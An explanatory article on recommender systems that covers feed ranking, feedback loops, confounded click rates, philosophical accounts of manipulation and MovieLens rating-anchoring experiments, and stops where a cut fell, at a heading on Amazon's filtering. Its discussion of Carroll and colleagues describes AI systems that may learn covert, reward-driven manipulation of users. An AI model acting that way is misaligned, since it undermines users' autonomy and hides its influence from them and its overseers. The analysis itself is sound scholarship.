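# When measuring users becomes manipulating them in recommender systems

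## How recommenders measure people, and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually based on predictions of what that user will do. Shops use recommenders to suggest purchases, streaming services use them to suggest films, and social media companies use them to fill the feed, the scrolling column of posts or videos that a user sees on opening the app. In the late 1990s, most recommenders matched similar items or similar people. If two people had liked the same five films and one of them liked a sixth, the system recommended it to the other. Current systems predict behaviour with large neural networks. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommended content makes up the overwhelming majority of what people now consume on these platforms.

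A company that runs a recommender learns about its users from their reactions to what it showed them, then uses those reactions to choose what to show them next. Its records therefore mix the users' tastes with the company's own earlier choices. When a number in those records goes up, the software may have become better at guessing what people like, their tastes may have changed, or the company may be counting different people. If people did change, whether the company manipulated them is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation means.

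### How an app builds a feed

When a user, say Ana, opens a short-video app that holds ten million clips, the app has a fraction of a second to put something on her screen. That is too little time to score every clip carefully, so a fast, rough first pass cuts the pool to perhaps a thousand candidates. The standard method is the "two-tower" design, which uses two neural networks. One turns what the company knows about Ana into a list of numbers, and the other turns each clip into a list of the same length. The software then fetches the clips whose lists are closest to hers.

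The idea descends from an older technique, matrix factorization, which many winning entries used in the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009. Matrix factorization gives each user a list of numbers *p* and each film a list *q*, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. To predict how well the two match, it multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

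score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

A computer adjusts the entries until the sums reproduce past ratings as closely as possible. Nobody decides in advance what each entry means, but one may turn out to track, say, romance versus horror.

Once the app has its thousand candidates, a slower model estimates how likely Ana is to take various actions with each of them: watch to the end, press "like", share it with a friend. These estimates also draw on context, such as the time of day, her device and what she has just been doing. The app then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

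score = w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + …

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on the weights given to each action. A finished view counts 1 point, a like 5 and a share 10. Ana has a 40% chance of finishing a clip on knife skills, a 2% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of sharing it, so it scores 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60. For a prank clip the chances are 25%, 4% and 3%, so it scores 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.75 and goes first. If an engineer lowers a share from 10 points to 2, the knife clip scores 0.52 and the prank clip 0.51, so the knife clip goes first, though nothing about Ana has changed. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, regard such targets as value judgements about what a good recommendation is. Many platforms set theirs to increase engagement, which is the total of such actions and time spent.

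The app shows the candidates in order of score, highest first. This exaggerates small differences, because a clip that scores a hundredth of a point lower may appear a screen or two further down, where few people scroll. The app then logs what it showed, in what position, and what Ana did. The company periodically retrains its models on the enlarged log and uses them to choose the next feeds. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop because recommendations affect the behaviour that later recommendations are based on.

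### What people say and what they do

The log can hold two kinds of evidence about Ana. Explicit feedback is what users say about items, such as star ratings and survey answers. Implicit feedback is behavior that the company reads as a sign of interest, such as clicks, viewing time and purchases.

Early recommenders relied mostly on ratings. Companies have since moved to implicit feedback, largely because there is much more of it. Users produce it by using the product, while many never rate anything. Ekstrand and Willemsen quote the engineer Xavier Amatriain, who drew on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, as finding that implicit signals work better than explicit ones "almost always". They are mostly better at picking items that people will respond to, which is also what most companies test for.

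Explicit feedback also has problems, because a rating depends partly on the form used to collect it. Jugovac and Jannach (2017), in *Interacting with Recommenders*, review experiments on rating scales and report that people answer differently on a scale from 0 to 10 than on one from −5 to 5. Both scales offer eleven options, but negative labels sound worse. People also take longer to use finer scales, so they rate fewer items.

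The larger difficulty is that neither kind of feedback is the preference itself. At a 2014 conference, Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out that his company's key measure, whether users watched films, did not distinguish a person who gets a lot out of the service from one who is addicted to it. Ekstrand and Willemsen consider someone who asks for documentaries but watches game shows. Her viewing record is consistent with two explanations. She may be wrong about what she wants, in which case her behaviour is the better guide and the company does well to ignore what she says. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour will make change harder. *Recommended Selves* (2026) claims more generally that behavioural signals correlate poorly with users' second-order desires, that is, their desires about which desires to have.

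### Why the log is never a neutral observation

Ana cannot click on a clip she never saw. Researchers use the term exposure to mean that a user was shown an item, whether or not the user responded, and it is the first thing to check in any log. A missing click is weak evidence of indifference if the clip appeared on Ana's screen, and no evidence of anything if it didn't.

The feedback loop can keep a recommender's mistakes from being corrected. Suppose an early model wrongly predicts that Ana doesn't care for cooking, so the app stops showing her cooking clips. A month later, her record contains no clicks on cooking, just as it would if the prediction had been right, so retraining on that record gives the model no evidence of the mistake. Her interest in cooking is now a latent preference, a taste she already has but has had little chance to show.

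De Pasquale and colleagues list further distortions in such data. Items near the top of a feed get clicks because of their position. Users choose which items to rate, so their ratings aren't a representative sample of the ratings they would give across all items. Some users follow the crowd, so their likes reflect what was already popular. Groups of users are also unevenly represented. When the model fits a group badly, its members get worse recommendations and engage less. If the company then trains on the most engaged users, it will know even less about that group.

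The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing items whose appeal to the user is uncertain and learning from the response. If the app occasionally shows Ana a cooking clip despite predicting that she won't like it, her response may reveal that the prediction was wrong. But users don't want most of the clips shown this way, so a company that watches its engagement figures closely will be tempted to explore little.

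### Three explanations for a rising click rate

Across the whole app, active users click on 10% of the cooking clips the app shows them in the first week of a month and 20% in the last week. Why did the rate double?

Suppose 1,000 people use the app in the first week and each sees ten cooking clips. They click 1,000 times in 10,000 exposures. Just before the last week, half of them stop using the app. The remaining 500 each see ten cooking clips that week and also click 1,000 times, but in only 5,000 exposures. Three different explanations fit these totals.

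*Better matching* alone can raise the click rate. Suppose each person likes either baking or grilling, clicks on 20% of those clips and ignores the rest. In the first week everyone gets five of each, so the overall rate is 10%. The models learn each person's preference, and by the last week bakers see only baking and grillers see only grilling. The rate is now 20%. No one's taste has changed, and the people who left did so for reasons unrelated to cooking.

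*Raised interest.* Each person starts with a 10% chance of clicking on a cooking clip of any sort. Weeks of cooking clips make people like cooking more, and the chance rises to 20%. This is a preference shift, a change in what users like rather than in what the system knows about them. Again, people leave for reasons unrelated to cooking.

The average click rate can rise because some users leave. Suppose half of users click on 20% of cooking clips and the other half click on none, for an average of 10%. If the second half get tired of seeing food and quit, the average doubles to 20%, even though the software has learned nothing and nobody's taste has changed.

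An analyst with access to each person's history could make some progress. If departures are the cause, the histories would show that the 500 who stayed were already clicking on 20% in the first week. Real histories are rarely this clear, because many people see only two or three cooking clips before they leave, and someone who ignored three badly chosen clips looks the same as someone who hates cooking.

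Even complete histories may not show whether a recommender has matched users' interests better or increased them. For example, a typical user might click on only one clip in the first week, about baking. The app then shows her only baking clips, and in the last week she clicks on two clips out of ten. Her log would be the same whether she always liked baking and the app detected it, or she first clicked by chance and developed the taste from the clips that followed.

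The missing information is the counterfactual, or what the same user would have done under a different recommender or none. No one can observe that for a single person, but an experiment can estimate it for a group. Suppose a company randomly assigns half its users to get cooking clips in their feeds as usual for a month, and the other half to get clips on other topics instead. At the end of the month, everyone, including people who quit, gets the same set of cooking clips, which the company draws at random from its whole stock without using the ranking model. The company has to write to the people who quit, and probably pay them, to come back and look at a few clips.

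With the numbers above, the click rates on that random set come out as follows.

| Cause of the rise | Exposed to cooking, still active | Exposed to cooking, left | Exposed to cooking, all | Kept from cooking, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better matching | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Raised interest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Departures | 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The clips in the random set are chosen without the ranking model's knowledge of who likes what. If better matching raised the click rate to 20% in people's own feeds, the rate falls back to 10% on the random set, because half of those clips don't match the viewer's tastes. If interest in cooking rose, the group that was shown cooking clips clicks more on the random set than the group that saw none.

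A company would be most inclined to skip the column for people who left, since they are expensive to reach and no longer customers. Without that column, the experiment can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. If departures were the cause, a company that tested only its active users would find 20% in the exposed group and 10% in the other group, where no one had left because of cooking clips. It would conclude that the clips make people like cooking, when they had only made some people leave.

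A real app would show some mixture of the three causes, and the people who answer the company's letter will differ from those who throw it away. A gap between the groups shows that a month of cooking clips changed how people respond to cooking clips, but not whether the month created a taste or brought out a latent one. Someone who had never come across a video about fermenting vegetables may discover that she loves them, and most people would be happy for a recommender to help them make that kind of discovery.

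### Why influence alone is not manipulation

Suppose that the experiment finds raised interest. The company has made people fonder of cooking. Has it manipulated them?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, and that influence is often the system's purpose. Software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, for example, works only if it changes what students believe about mathematics. A person might well ask a recommender to influence her in that way. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to decide which influences are harmful. But that definition would include the maths software, so calling a system manipulative would no longer imply that there was anything wrong with it.

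An uninfluenced person can't serve as the standard either. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say in *Online Manipulation* that no such person exists, because everyone's choices are influenced by other people. On their account, autonomy means governing oneself by one's own reasons while subject to such influences.

Ordering a feed can be manipulative even though some clip has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), as revised in March 2026, has an example that helps show why. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview, and so is a rival for the job. Jones is bound to bump into people, but that does not entitle him to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the order of a feed will always have some influence, but it may still be wrong to use the order for certain ends or in certain ways.

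Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, and they separate which influences are manipulative from when manipulation is wrong. Everyday speech doesn't separate the two, since saying that somebody manipulated a friend is normally a complaint. Legislators have their own definitions. Three philosophical and technical accounts are most relevant to recommenders, and they disagree about whether the cooking clips example counts as manipulation.

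### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, both happen in the open. A car dealer who wants her staff to work late can persuade them by arguing that summer evenings bring customers or by offering overtime pay, and the staff decide. If she coerces them by threatening to fire them, she takes away their acceptable options, but they still know why they give in. A manipulator interferes with how people decide, so they act without understanding what influenced them.

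The influence need not harm the person. In one of their examples, a woman intends to spend the evening drinking, though she agrees she should not. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober and is better off by her own standards, but she has still been manipulated, because she thought the decision was her own when her friends had arranged it.

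People never know everything about what affects them, so the definition needs a limit on what counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues base that limit on the assumptions that people ordinarily and reliably make. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that a health department put it there to discourage him from smoking. The same picture would be a hidden influence if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to print it so that people would drink instead of smoking. In the app, a user who assumes that cooking clips appear because she seems to enjoy them is not under hidden influence as long as that is roughly true. If the company showed her the clips late at night because it had found that they keep tired people scrolling, her assumption would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

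The clearest industry example from Susser and colleagues is a Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could tell when users as young as fourteen felt "worthless" or "insecure", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Susser and colleagues call this practice manipulative beyond any doubt. Facebook denied offering such targeting.

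The standard objection is that manipulation is often obvious. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, but people still call them manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who keeps seeing advertisements for baby products online as she nears thirty. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues have an answer to cases where a person sees the influence. If she cannot resist it, it is coercion. If she can resist it but gives in, she has been moved by bad reasons. Neither description fits Zaire very well, since no one has forced her to do anything and an advertisement for prams is hardly even a bad reason.

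Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman stops manipulating as soon as his customer sees through him. Policy would then shift from restraining the salesman towards training the public to be alert. This objection loses some force because Susser and colleagues separate manipulation, which requires success, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could act against the practices without waiting to see whether they had manipulated anyone.

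Susser and colleagues' definition raises a more awkward problem for recommenders, because it counts hidden influence as manipulation only when someone intends it to be hidden. The app's models, trained only to raise viewing time, might come to favour cooking clips late at night without users or anyone at the company noticing. On a strict reading, nobody has manipulated the users, and the less the company knows about its own product, the safer it is from the charge of manipulation.

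Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people by causing a loss of autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence about people and cannot infer it from the definition of manipulation.

### Influence indifferent to reasons

Klenk's own account defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method, and doesn't require the influence to be hidden. He proposes that a person acts manipulatively if and only if they aim to get someone else to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and they disregard whether that method reveals to the other person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the method even if it showed the other person no such reason.

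Klenk first called such influence "careless". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that he switched to "indifferent" because readers kept imagining lazy manipulators, when manipulators often take great pains. They are indifferent only to whether the target comes to see reasons. He borrows the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments, but only because she thinks arguments will win this particular election. She is still manipulating the voters, even though the reasons she gives them are good.

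The account suits software because a method of influence can have a function even if nobody intended its effects. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a website owner who uses an automated A/B test, which tries two designs on live visitors and installs whichever sells more. The winning design may make it very hard to cancel a subscription. The owner never intended this and may not know about it, but the design is in place only because it sells more. Klenk describes YouTube's "watch next" suggestions in the same terms. The system selects whatever serves its goal, regardless of whether, for example, an extremist video gives a viewer any reason to watch it.

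The indifference account covers the case of the app that no one had looked into. The app shows late-night cooking clips because they raise viewing time, which the account counts as manipulation regardless of what anyone at the company knew.

But the same criterion makes nearly everything else manipulative too. In the case of better matching, bakers got baking, grillers got grilling and no one's taste changed. That feed still counts as manipulative, because its ranking formula contained probabilities of clicking and liking but no term for reasons. Klenk accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulative as well. In 2021 he answered that calling an influence manipulative does not imply that it is wrong. That is consistent, but it leaves the hard part, deciding which manipulative feeds are objectionable, to a further theory. By 2024 he was treating the concept's breadth as an open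 problem. He wrote that if generative AI systems turned out to be manipulative by their nature, the concept would blur the line it was meant to draw between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

A company could also dispute the verdict on its own feed by saying that it trains on clicks because they are its best evidence of what people have reason to watch. Klenk suggests checking such claims by comparing what the system showed with what it would have shown if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A rougher check is to look at what the company does when its staff find a class of clips that people click on and later wish they had not. If it keeps rewarding those clicks, a concern for people's reasons does not explain why it chose to measure clicks.

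### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues come from computer science and want something an auditor could measure. They describe four features that could be used to define manipulation, and a difficulty with each, but they do not offer a definition themselves.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. An engineer can check for one by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and looking for a path from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to the reward. The incentive depends on what the reward counts. If the app's model is rewarded only for Ana's next click, making her fonder of cooking can't raise its reward beyond that click. If it is rewarded for all her clicks in a month, an early change in her taste raises its reward for weeks. The company's headline figure, the click rate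 among active users, creates a stranger incentive, because a model that drove away everyone with no interest in cooking would improve it.

An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system may never find the manipulative strategy that would be rewarded, and a model with random settings could behave manipulatively without any reward for doing so. Carroll and colleagues therefore add *intent*, which they define without making any claim about machine minds. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One proposed test is to alter how the system's actions affect people and see whether it changes its behaviour to maintain its influence. There is no agreed way to measure intent, nor any agreed threshold. But without the intent condition, a system that did something harmful once while trying random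 actions would count as a manipulator.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it, siding with Susser and colleagues against Klenk. Covertness is difficult to measure because it is unclear how much a user has to know before the influence stops being covert. Most users know that an app picks their clips, few know what it optimises, and sometimes the engineers do not know why a certain clip was chosen. Asking people whether an app has changed them is also unreliable, because some will say yes only because they were asked.

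*Harm* is included because some influences that look manipulative seem harmless or even good. Many more people register as organ donors when they have to opt out rather than opt in, mainly because few bother to change a default. Carroll and colleagues adopt an existing definition, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition again requires a counterfactual, as well as a judgement about what "better off" means. People will divide along political lines over that judgement when the clips concern contentious subjects.

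An auditor can use the four features to decide what to investigate, but they do not combine into a verdict on a particular feed. The auditor might establish that an app had an incentive to change its users and that few of them understood how it worked, but get no clear result on intent and find that experts disagree about harm. Carroll and colleagues give no rule for such a case. They conclude only that, without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, no one can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, and they think this justifies precautions.

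Carroll and colleagues' discussion of harm also bears on the choice of comparison group in the cooking experiment. Comparing users with their former selves is not enough, because people change over a month anyway, and some changes, such as becoming better informed, are not harmful. The comparison has to be with how the same people would have changed without the recommender. That could mean several things, and they list a feed in random order, a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, and no platform at all. In the experiment, the comparison group still had a feed, which the same models filled with other topics. If those other clips happened to make people hungry, the measured effect of the cooking clips would be smaller, and the company would have measured a different effect with a different comparison group.

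## Predicted ratings that changed users' own ratings on MovieLens

MovieLens is a free film recommendation site that a research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. Users rate films they have seen, from half a star to five stars, and the site predicts how they would rate the others. The prediction appears with each film's poster, on the same page where users can enter their own rating, so someone who comes back to rate a film they have just watched may see the prediction before entering a rating.

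The site uses her rating as evidence of her taste when it makes later predictions, and also to check how accurate its earlier prediction was. Both uses assume that she would have given the same rating without seeing that prediction.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, tested that assumption by asking MovieLens users to rate films a second time. Some users saw no prediction. Others saw what looked like an ordinary prediction but was their own first rating, which the researchers had randomly raised by one point, lowered by one point or left unchanged. Users tended to rate towards the number they saw, whether or not it was accurate.

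*Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a university lecture that summarises the experiments, reports that even without any interference, only 60% of repeated ratings matched the first. The share rose when users saw an "accurate" prediction, but that prediction was the user's own earlier rating, so the rise may reflect the same drift towards the displayed number rather than more careful rating.

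Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, which gives a site some reason not to distort its predictions wholesale. This is weaker protection for users' own ratings, since a user can sense that the predictions are off without knowing how far her ratings have shifted.

### Ratings given straight after viewing

The people in the 2003 experiment were rating films from memory, and they may have half forgotten some of them. If a user can't recall whether she thought a film was worth three stars or four, a displayed "4" can lead her to choose four. If forgetting explains the effect, the problem would be limited to old memories, and a site could avoid it by asking for ratings soon after people watch a film.

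In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore collected ratings immediately after people watched or read something for the first time. Their 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, had reported three laboratory experiments, with figures for each group.

In the first, 206 paid participants watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom for at least twenty minutes and then rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw what they took to be a personal prediction, which the researchers had randomly set to either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Some saw it before the episode, some saw it after, and a third group saw it before with a warning that the system was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative. Participants who saw no prediction gave the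 episode 3.22 stars on average.

| How the prediction appeared | Mean rating after seeing 1.5 | Mean rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, with the warning | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People rated the episode a minute after it ended, so poor memory can't explain a gap of more than half a star. The second row shows that a number seen only after watching moved ratings about as much as one seen beforehand, even though it came too late to change how much people enjoyed the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect probably arises while people are working out what to answer. This is good evidence that the record of preferences is wrong, but not that preferences shifted. With about thirty people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest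 extra effect of seeing the number first.

The second experiment used a real recommender trained on the first group's ratings. For each of 197 new participants, it chose a show they had not seen and predicted their rating. The researchers showed each participant the original prediction, the prediction raised by 1.5 stars, the prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. They subtracted the original prediction from the rating each participant gave. The average difference was 0.40 stars for people who saw the raised prediction and −0.12 for those who saw the lowered one. It was 0.13 for those who saw the original prediction, close to the 0.14 for those who saw none.

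In the third study, 61 people rated jokes. Each rated fifty to train the system, then forty more while seeing predicted ratings, most of which the researchers had shifted up or down by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. Ratings moved in the same direction as the shift, roughly linearly, by 0.35 stars for every star. The effect varied widely, with some people's ratings closely following the altered predictions and a few people's tending slightly the other way.

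The figure of 0.35, now the standard summary of this research, comes from ratings of jokes. In the television experiments, the displayed ratings also differed by three stars between the high and low groups, and users' own ratings differed by 0.23 stars for each star of that difference in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second. A joke takes seconds to read and people may hold no firm opinion of it, so the effect for films might be closer to the effect for television.

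### Anchoring or information

Psychologists call this pattern anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to fall too close to a number they saw first. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw higher numbers on the wheel guessed higher, even though the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the question.

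Users may treat a recommender's prediction as advice about their own taste. The prediction draws on their past ratings and those of similar people, so someone hesitating between three stars and four might sensibly give it some weight. The warning condition seems to support this interpretation, but only weakly. A pure anchor should work equally well whoever supplies it, yet the gap fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars once participants heard that the system was unfinished. Adomavicius and colleagues accordingly describe the effect as more than a numerical one. However, the spread of ratings within the groups implies a standard error of about 0.35 stars on that 0.45-star fall, so chance could easily have produced it.

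Two later findings suggest that people don't use predicted ratings only as information about what they will like. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which participants had to listen to songs and could then buy them at a price they named. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even though they had just heard the song and were spending real money. In another experiment, with jokes, other users' average rating influenced people about as much as a personal prediction did. An average is much weaker evidence of one person's taste, so people who were using the ratings only as information should have given it less weight. When both numbers appeared together, people did rely more on the personal one, as they would if they were using it as information. People probably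 use the ratings as information but are also influenced by the displayed number itself.

Users could not easily have guessed what the researchers were doing, because a person who sees a predicted rating assumes that it is the site's honest estimate. Altering the prediction is therefore a hidden influence in the sense of Susser and colleagues. The same would be true of a shop that inflated its predictions to sell more, and it was true of OkCupid when it displayed false match scores. In normal operation, however, MovieLens shows its honest estimates, makes no money from them and does not display them to change users' ratings.

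On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether it reveals reasons to the person influenced. A predicted rating can give a user a reason to watch or skip a film when she is choosing one. The site also shows her the prediction when she rates a film she has watched, though by then she can judge the film better herself. A company that learned that the prediction changed users' ratings, but left it next to the rating box because this made its predictions look better, would be indifferent to users' reasons, and Klenk would call that manipulative.

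### What a biased rating does to later predictions

Suppose users would give a film 3.0 stars on average, but the site shows them all a prediction of 4.0. If each rating moves 35% of the way from the user's own opinion to the prediction, the average rating will be 3.35. Engineers who compare the predictions with these ratings will find an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1.0.

Now an engineer proposes a new model, which predicts 2.4 stars for the film. It is more accurate than the old model, with an error of 0.6 stars instead of 1.0. Measured against the recorded ratings, though, the new model appears to be off by 0.95 and the old one by 0.65. The engineer would keep the old model, because a test on past ratings favours the model whose predictions users saw when they gave those ratings.

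Ratings influenced by predictions also make training worse. For example, two users might each give a film 3.5 stars, one after seeing a prediction of 4.5 and the other after seeing 2.5. Under the same assumption, the first would have given it about 3.0 without seeing a prediction, and the second about 4.0. A recommender that looks for people with similar ratings will match them as if they agreed, and will use each one's ratings to choose films for the other.

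An honest mistake of this kind tends to shrink over time, because each new rating is closer to the truth than the prediction that influenced it. It shrinks slowly if the site keeps its old data. For example, ten fake accounts might give five stars to a film that every real user would give three, on a site that predicts the average rating so far. After ninety real users rated the film one after another, the average would be 3.20 if the displayed average did not affect their ratings, but 3.45 with the 35% pull. Sami calls this sort of manipulation "(somewhat) self-sustaining".

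These calculations probably exaggerate the harm from unaltered predictions. If people really moved a third of the way towards whatever prediction they saw, showing them unaltered predictions should have brought their ratings much closer to those predictions. In the joke experiment, the typical distance between rating and prediction was 0.99 stars when people saw an unaltered prediction and 1.07 when they saw none. In the second television experiment, it was 0.97 with a prediction and 0.95 without, which is no improvement. The samples are small, but they suggest that showing unaltered predictions makes a recommender look a few per cent more accurate than it is, and that large distortions occur only when predictions are badly wrong or deliberately altered.

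Even a small distortion in MovieLens ratings could affect a lot of other research, because the site publishes them and researchers have used them in thousands of papers as a standard test of new recommendation methods.

### Redrawing, hiding and correcting the number

In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tried to prevent predicted ratings from biasing users as they entered their own. They compared seven ways of displaying a prediction, all similar to designs already in use. Graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, but none of the seven removed the bias.

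Part of the explanation is what psychologists call scale compatibility. When the prediction is "4.2 out of 5" and the question also asks for a number out of five, the user can simply reuse the predicted number. A prediction shown as a picture first has to be converted into a number. Scale compatibility can't be the whole cause, since star ratings also changed how many cents people offered for songs. Netflix has since switched to predicting a "percent match" and asking for a thumb up or down, so the prediction and the rating no longer use the same scale. In their 2022 review, Adomavicius and colleagues listed this change as something still to test. A drawback of a like-or-dislike scale is that it made users' answers more positive in a study by Cosley and colleagues.

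Leaving out the predicted rating worked better. In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues describe, participants saw lists of top recommendations with or without predicted ratings. Lists with ratings produced the usual bias, but lists without them produced no discernible bias. Recommending an item apparently doesn't bias people's later ratings if no predicted rating comes with it. This is an easy solution for a site that mainly offers ranked lists. MovieLens users would lose more, because a predicted rating helps them tell an adequate film from an excellent one. The site could still show the predicted rating when people choose a film and hide it when they rate one, though they may remember it.

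The remaining option is to correct the ratings afterwards. With a known pull of 35%, the arithmetic is simple:

own opinion = (rating − 0.35 × displayed prediction) ÷ 0.65

Nobody knows how strongly a prediction pulls a given person's rating of a given film. If someone sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives a rating of 3.5, a pull of 0.35 implies an opinion of about 3.0, but the 0.17 from the second television experiment implies about 3.3. For someone who tends to move away from predictions, correcting for a pull toward them would make the rating less accurate.

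In a more elaborate correction, Zhang and colleagues (2017) modelled users as conforming to past ratings close to an item's quality and reacting against those far from it. Their method predicted ratings somewhat better, but those ratings came from the same kind of biased record, so predicting them better does not show that the method recovers what people would have said unprompted. To test that, a site needs some unprompted ratings, which it could collect by hiding the prediction from a random sample of users.

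Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues (2013) instead showed users examples of films they had rated before, to compare with the film they were rating. The users' ratings became more consistent. The 2003 experiment suggests that consistency can come from a prompt as well as from a clear opinion, but here the prompts were at least the user's own judgements and not the system's guess about the film in question.

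### What recommendations do to expectations

Numbers displayed on MovieLens have also changed how many films people rate. Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009), in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, told users how many films the median user had rated. Those below the median increased their monthly ratings by 530%, and those above it cut theirs by 62%. A recommender trained on these ratings would have more data on casual users and receive less new data on the most active ones, without any change in their tastes.

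In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) reported a larger field experiment on the period before people watch a film, which followed 1,006 MovieLens users for about six months in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. One film from each group, chosen at random, became eligible for the "top picks" at the top of the user's home page. Another appeared only in surveys, which showed its title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give it and how sure they were. The third was a control that appeared in neither. Because the films in a group had similar predictions, the researchers could separate the effect of recommending a film from the site's tendency to recommend films people are likely to enjoy anyway.

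Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Appearing in a survey, which is exposure without a recommendation, added 0.2 percentage points, and being eligible for recommendation added another 1.8. These figures cover only the groups in which the user had come across one of the films. They also depend on how viewing is inferred, since MovieLens cannot observe it. Under a looser measure, which counts any new rating, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3. On both measures, recommendation increased viewing beyond the effect of exposure alone.

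One explanation is that recommendations change what people expect. In their plan for the experiment, *The Value of Recommender Systems* (2021), Aridor and colleagues cited the 2003 study and predicted that users' expected ratings would move towards the site's. They found no such movement on average. Expected ratings moved only where users had been unsure, and even at the highest level of uncertainty, a recommendation brought the expected rating only about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction.

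That is tiny next to the laboratory effects, but differences in design could explain the gap. Aridor and colleagues note that they asked about unseen films, while Cosley and colleagues asked about seen ones. The estimate from Aridor and colleagues is also conservative, because users who were persuaded enough to watch a film dropped out of the comparison. Anchoring may also have been weaker because their surveys left out the predicted rating, which in the earlier experiments was either on the screen or fresh in users' minds. Both results would make sense if the anchoring effect fades within days, but as of 2022 researchers had hardly studied how long it lasts.

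Recommendations had a much clearer effect on curiosity. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its details page, which has the synopsis, cast and trailer, from 1.2% to 5.7%, while including it in a survey made no difference. Users who opened the page ended up with expectations about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction. The researchers did not randomise who looked, so the page may not have caused all of that shift. Still, a user who watches a trailer and decides that the site was right has been given reasons, and the trailer itself would be hard to call manipulation even under Klenk's broad definition.

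*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), a revised version of the study, again finds that information matters more than exposure, and adds that information matters most for less experienced users. A recommender has the least data about these users, so its predictions for them are likely to be among its least accurate.

Outside researchers can now study such expectations. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens used a row of its home page to ask users what they expected of films they had not seen. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) released the answers, with logs of the recommendations those users saw, in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*. Unlike ordinary ratings, the data let researchers distinguish a film that a user ignored because she expected to dislike it from one she knew too little about. But users chose whether to answer, and the site kept recommending films as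 usual. If someone's expectations changed after a recommendation, the cause may have been something else, such as a review or a friend's advice, and researchers could not tell from the logs.

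## Amazon's purchase correlations and the sales they cause

MovieLens has to ask its users for ratings, but a shop already has a record of what its customers bought. In the late 1990s, Amazon began using that record to make suggestions. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes the method, called item-to-item collaborative filtering. Amazon used it for the lists headed "customers who bought this also bought" on its product pages.

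If Amazon shows a second book to people who are looking at the first, some of them will buy it, and the two books will then look more closely connected in the sales record.

### How item-to-item filtering works

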